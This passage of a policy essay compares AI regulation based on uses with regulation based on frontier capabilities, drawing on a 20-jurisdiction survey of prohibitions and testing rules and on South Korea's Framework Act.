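If 30% of the exposed hospitals repaired the flaw each month, only about 118 would still be exposed after six months. The delay is therefore much more useful when a government also helps hospitals to act quickly. Defenders may also need the restricted model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that protecting critical infrastructure will require wide use of frontier models, because those models are especially likely to be good at defence. A rule that kept a new model from everyone would waste much of the delay, which security teams could use if they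 were given access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A rule on frontier developers could also give defenders a head start each time a new ability emerges, since new abilities tend to appear first in closed models. The head start may be longer than the measured gap, because some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, and they can't do this with a model that only its developer can use.

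Delaying a dangerous AI capability helps less when defences against it take a long time to put in place. A hospital can install a software patch in an afternoon, but six months is little time to develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population. For biological weapons, a rule that only delays a capability needs to be combined with other barriers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### What other governments chose

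Most governments have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law.

Their clearest evidence on the choice between regulating use and regulating capability comes from 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities, and none of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. Ten of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates. Some of these are ethical principles, such as a rule that AI should not be able to hurt or deceive people autonomously, so they offer little evidence of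 how a capability law would work in practice.

These counts cover only prohibitions, and they give minor and major bans the same weight. Schwab and colleagues did not choose the jurisdictions to be representative, and they left out military AI. They also acknowledge that they based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete.

Rules on testing show a similar pattern. The paper identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, and 90 of them allow or require developers and users to check themselves. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's law, apply to the company that built the model. (The paper's abstract lists only the EU as having such a duty, but its detailed results include both.) Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only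 the EU's has the power to act on its findings.

These countries probably prefer rules on use more for practical reasons than because of any theory about where the risk lies. They can regulate their own banks, employers and hospitals right away, but they can't easily inspect or license a company based elsewhere, and if they demand too much, the company may stop selling there. That makes rules on frontier models less attractive to them, even though foreign companies would pay most of the cost.

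Countries without strong rules may still benefit from rules made elsewhere. According to Schwab and colleagues, researchers disagree about how far European rules will spread. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and write full documentation only for its European customers, so documentation requirements may not help anyone outside Europe. Safety measures built into the model are more likely to spread, because making a separate version for each market is expensive.

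Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study that has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models on its own initiative. Its 2025 Framework Act and implementing decree combine both approaches. The law can cover a model because of its training compute, its designation by an authority, or how and where someone uses it. The law then requires AI businesses, both developers and deployers, to assess and manage risks. A Korean hospital and an American frontier developer could therefore both have duties under the Act, for different reasons.

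The law is less complete than its list of triggers suggests. It mentions critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but not weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI, the dangers that most concern advocates of capability-based rules. It also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Financial companies have voluntary guidelines for reporting AI incidents to their supervisor, but these cover only that sector. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a further notice for developers above the compute threshold, which may fill part of the gap.
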